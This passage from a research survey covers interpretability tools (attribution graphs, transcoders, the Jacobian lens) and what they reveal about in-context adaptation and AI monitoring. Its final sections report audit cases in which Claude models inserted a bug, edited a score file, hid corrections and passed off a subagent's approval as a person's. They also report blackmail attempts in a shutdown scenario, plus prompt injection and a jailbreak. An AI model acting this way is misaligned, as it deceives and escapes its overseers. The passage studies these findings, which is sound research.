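Most of these results show that a model represents its context, but not whether the representation affects what the model writes. Lubana and colleagues made one causal test, on the graph task. They replaced the last word's code with another word's and checked whether the model then predicted the other word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictable part, but it didn't work with any standard SAE. Four out of nine is weak support for a causal effect, and they leave systematic interventions to future work. In a layer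 about 81% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part stopped dominating the code. They suggest that the model discards context it no longer needs as it settles on the next token. If so, the method is least informative in the layers closest to the output.

Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with 30 features and found that high-level temporal features changed the subject of its text while keeping it more coherent than standard features did, which often made the model repeat a word. As with any steering, this shows only that the directions can influence the output. Luo and colleagues studied a more natural case, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. They report that slow features retain signs of the injection over long contexts and causally affect a monitor's judgement. This result connects stored information to a decision but doesn't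 explain how the model extracted the information from the text.

Der and colleagues try to trace the connection with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, averaging reduces the number of candidate features in the graph from about 128,000 to 5,000. They applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which the chatbot went from refusing requests to producing repetitive nonsense. The graph led from the nonsense back to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph built from per-token features led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The graph built with averaging makes more sense, but they chose the conversation and assembled the simplified graph by hand.

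They checked the graphs by adding activation along one feature's direction throughout a turn and measuring the change in another feature. For the 40 strongest connections in each graph, the change almost always had the predicted sign. The predicted size was less accurate for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and accuracy fell as conversations got longer. These interventions test the links between features, but not the features' effect on the model's answer.

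A separate test used a system prompt with 12 instructions and eight questions, each of which called for one of the instructions. The instruction to show the working in maths problems accounted for 6.2% of the system prompt's estimated influence when the question was neutral, and 7.0% when the user asked for 347 times 28. The relevant instruction gained influence for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave almost the same increases, so averaging made the graph easier to read but did not reveal a route from instruction to answer that an ordinary SAE had missed.

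## Tools applied to production models

Der and colleagues built their attribution graphs with a method Anthropic had developed for its own deployed models. The company's researchers have since added the Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is ready to output. Both tools can reveal information that never appears in a model's output, but they reveal much more about what the model has inferred from its context than about how it inferred it.

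### Tracing an answer through features

An attribution graph traces one answer on one prompt, with features as its nodes and their estimated contributions as its edges. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced in 2025, relies on transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and reproduces what comes out, again using only a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimated MLP output at layer m is

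ŷₘ = Σ Wₖₘ zₖ, with k running over all layers up to m,

where zₖ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and the matrices Wₖₘ come from training the transcoder.

Substituting these estimates for the MLPs gives a replacement model. To draw a graph, researchers first run the original model on the prompt. They then fix the attention patterns at their values from that run and add the transcoders' errors back as separate error nodes. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this is because the error nodes supply everything the transcoders miss. The match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer. Barez and colleagues report a harder test, in which the transcoders' estimates completely replace the model's activations. The most likely next token then matches the original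 model's on only about half of the prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also argues that the replacement model should be judged as a whole, because changing it should have the same effect as changing the original in the same way. By this standard, transcoders did substantially worse than replacements that keep the model's own neurons, even though transcoders reproduced the output of individual layers about as well as some of those replacements.

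### Where the model looks

Holding attention fixed keeps the arithmetic simple, because each head's effect is then linear. The contribution of a feature at one token to a feature at another is

strength of the source feature × attention × weight,

added up over the heads. With a strength of 2, attention of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, the contribution is 0.9. The graph records this number without explaining why the head gave that token 0.9 of its attention. If the attention had been 0.1, the contribution would have been only 0.1.

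A graph with fixed attention leaves out how the model directs its attention, which is a serious omission for anyone studying learned adaptation. An induction head is useful because it attends to the right token, and Wang and colleagues found that examples help each other mainly by redirecting attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to include it. Because an SAE can rewrite the residual stream as a sum of features, the score that compares a query with a key becomes a sum over pairs of features:

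score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + bias and error terms.

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature fᵢ at the current token, bⱼ is the strength of feature gⱼ at the earlier token, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Sorting the feature pairs by the size of their terms shows which pairs led the head to attend to the earlier token.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge between two features. This is hard when the features are many layers apart, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 30 heads per layer, over 24 million routes pass through one head in each of five layers. The researchers therefore use an SAE at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. The disadvantage is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt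 studied.

Researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older kind of graph showed little more than a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but the new method recovered both steps of the induction circuit. Heads at the first "Sally" attend to the title before it and mark the name as an aunt's. Heads at the second "Aunt" then attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

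To check this, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the keys of the 3–10% of heads that contributed most. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. When the researchers also kept the other heads from changing where they attended, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get this effect. Other heads probably compensate in the intact model, so here too more than one circuit seems to produce the same answer.

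This is good causal evidence about a small piece of learned adaptation in a deployed model, and it shows that the production version is more complicated than the circuit in small transformers. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue", part of the score at the second "Mary" came from matching "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in the simple circuit. Another part came from matching features for aunts' names with each other, and the heads also had a general bias towards names. Tests on random tokens would miss the last two influences.

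The method also works on a task related to the antonym task. Haiku answers "grand" (large) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Certain heads turn "small" into "large", and they rely on features for opposites at the current token. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "small". But this prompt states the task in words, so the result doesn't show how a model gets from "wet → dry, early → late" to the same features. Kamath and colleagues leave in-context learning to future work.

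The method also explains only individual attention scores, while attention depends on how the scores compare. A token with a score of 5 gets nearly all the attention if its only competitor scores 0, but about 5% if that competitor scores 8. The researchers can inspect every score, but they have no automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed that feature.

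### Features that change as a text continues

A September 2025 Anthropic note deals directly with features and in-context learning, in a broad sense of the latter term. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the features active on English texts with those active on their French translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one.

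The overlap was higher for longer texts. This could mean that the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, or that irrelevant features add to the score. To find out, the researchers compared single sentences from paired paragraphs. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, but in unrelated English and French paragraphs they overlapped less. Both results fit the idea that the model's representation becomes more specific to the text.

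The note reports that features depend on how much text came before. A learning procedure might produce this change, but the change doesn't identify one. The researchers didn't test learning from worked examples or intervene on any features, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings presented for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

### Replacement models that take a different route

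A replacement model that gives the right answers may still compute them differently from the original, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a problem of mechanistic faithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the ICML conference, describes a specific version of the problem using a toy model of logical operations with a known circuit. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

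Suppose a model computes B from A, and then C from B in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder can have a single feature for A that writes both B and C. The original model and the replacement model built from the transcoder give the same outputs on ordinary prompts, but if we remove B, the original loses C and the replacement keeps it. In a study of learned adaptation, B might be the vector that represents the task, so a graph of the replacement model would omit the step that researchers wanted to explain.

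Results from toy models can't show how often this happens in Claude, but they are a good reason to test the steps of a graph by intervening in the original model, as Kamath and colleagues did with "Aunt Sally".

### What a model is poised to say

Researchers have to build a new attribution graph for each prompt, whereas the Jacobian lens needs one matrix per layer, which they can reuse on any prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

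To see how the lens works, imagine changing the activation at one token very slightly and measuring how the final vectors change at that token and all later ones. A matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, describes the effect. The Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what that prompt happens to do with the information, so the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ ≥ t.

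To read an activation h, the method computes Jh and compares it with the stored direction for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. This gives a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and compares h itself with those directions. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though that word is in neither the prompt nor Sonnet's answer, "8". To test whether Sonnet uses it, the researchers swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" (for example, 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3) and left everything else the same. Sonnet then answered "6".

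Across 50 questions, swapping the direction for the middle step, such as "spider" in a question whose answer is "8", produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model computes the animal first, and that the swap didn't work merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

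Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be formed by combining a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations but has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. For a larger set of two-step questions, they constructed a vector for the middle step without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it held only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space components fixed.

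One of their prompts resembles the slot-machine tasks. It lists past choices between A and B, ending with A, says that the latest outcome made the model happy or sad, and tells the model to consider repeating or switching. The lens shows words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reverses the model's choice in both versions. This is strong evidence that the model represents its decision before it answers. It is much weaker evidence about learning from reward, because the prompt names both strategies and the latest outcome is enough to choose between them. Temporal-difference learning makes small adjustments to a number, and it's hard to see how a list of words would reveal those.

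### Adaptation without the J-space

To test what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. About 25 directions are typically active at once, so this removed only part of the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

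Even so, with the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and performance on summaries, translation and analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, so Sonnet could probably still sort our film reviews with the usual labels. Repeating the test with swapped labels would show whether learning a new mapping depends on the J-space.

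The lens seems to miss at least one kind of adaptation. Sonnet can continue a passage with line breaks at about the right width, which it has to work out from the earlier lines. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens during this task, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and in one passage the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

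Sonnet also continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, but it said French when asked to name the language. This is weaker evidence than the line breaks, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question and not at those of the passage.

### Procedures and their results

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) find much of it impressive but raise several doubts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the commentators, expects the lens to reveal a model's variables but little about the algorithms that compute them. Gurnee and colleagues likewise write that they have not identified what brings a representation into the J-space.

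In experiments with lists of words, after Sonnet had read the names of eight animals, the lens showed mostly animal words, including some that hadn't appeared yet. The model had evidently recognized the category. When the list changed to colours, the animal words disappeared from the top of the readout within a few words. The lens showed the old and new categories, but not how the model compared the items or how much weight it gave to each.

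The lens also doesn't show how words relate to each other. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any sign of how the model connects them. In the film-review prompt, the model has to learn how the words connect. "Good", "bad", "positive" and "negative" might appear whether or not the labels are swapped. A word such as "opposite" could reveal the swap, and researchers could then remove that word to see whether the answers return to normal. Even then, they would have found the model's conclusion about the task but not how the model reached it.

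Nanda describes a possible exception, which he found with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia in Qwen 3.6 27B. The model's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases, and the lens often showed ones meaning "what does it mean" after ambiguous text. Steering against them made the model worse at recognizing the context. For example, it normally recognized "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but with steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda's best guess is that these tokens represent a procedure for resolving ambiguity that the model has selected.

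If he is right, the lens can sometimes show which procedure a model is running, but not the procedure's steps. The results are preliminary, with only two hand-picked prompts in each category. Removing the tokens also had much less effect than steering against them, so the steering may have disrupted something else.

The three also repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen and reproduced the findings on multilingual text, but not those on arithmetic or on planning rhymes. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so that test didn't show that Qwen used the middle step. Nanda suggests that Qwen may be too weak for some of these tasks or that the replication contained mistakes. He would use the lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them, because he expects many false positives.

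The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention another reason for caution. In earlier work at Anthropic, a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. A model can evidently report the result of a calculation without being able to report the method. Since the lens is meant to find what a model can put into words, it may also miss the method.

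### What audits have looked for

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They also examined a case from the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. They wanted to know what the models had recognized or intended without saying so.

| Model | What it did | Words in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored invented search results without saying why | fake, injection, fraud |
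| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a bug, so decided to insert one | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited a score file instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
| Opus 4.6 | Silently corrected a tool's wrong output | hiding, secret |
| Opus 4.6 | Presented a subagent's approval as a person's | fake, fraud, unsafe |

These readings could help an auditor decide which transcripts to examine more closely. But they come from a few selected cases and don't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong. They also concern what a model recognizes or intends at one moment, which it may not have learned from the conversation.

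A test of Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to adaptation, because the model's behaviour depended on whether it took the situation to be real. Sonnet plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, Sonnet wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

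Nanda objects that the intervention may work partly by preventing Sonnet from writing certain words, which would change its later reasoning. He still expects some effect beyond that. The experiment gives good reason to think Sonnet's inference about the situation affects what it does, but it doesn't explain how Sonnet made the inference.

The researchers also examined 12 conversations, of up to about 8,000 tokens, in which an assistant drifts out of character. At the start of the assistant's turns, the lens often showed "disclaimer" and "fictional". The same words appeared when a system prompt told Sonnet to play a role, but not when it spoke as Claude. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that a model can play a role while its underlying knowledge stays the same. But another model wrote the conversations, so Sonnet may only have been reacting to replies that it wouldn't have given.

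The published rates combine all the assistant's turns, so they don't show whether the signal grew or faded as the character drifted. Breaking them down by turn would be an easy way to track an adaptation over time, and would be even more informative in conversations that Sonnet wrote itself.

### Reasoning on the page

When a model writes out its reasoning, a monitor can read some of the intermediate steps without a lens. Removing J-space directions reduced Sonnet's performance on maths problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing can replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

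Nanda considers written reasoning extremely useful for monitoring current models, because those models need it for the hardest tasks. But as models become able to do more before producing each token, they may no longer have to write down the steps that matter most for safety. He doesn't expect this kind of monitoring to work forever, and sees tools like the lens as a complement and a backup.

A monitor for an agent on a long task could both read what the agent writes and check the lens when the agent makes a decision. It could still miss a habit that the agent has picked up from its context and follows automatically. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, and their line-break experiment shows that a harmless adaptation can bypass it.
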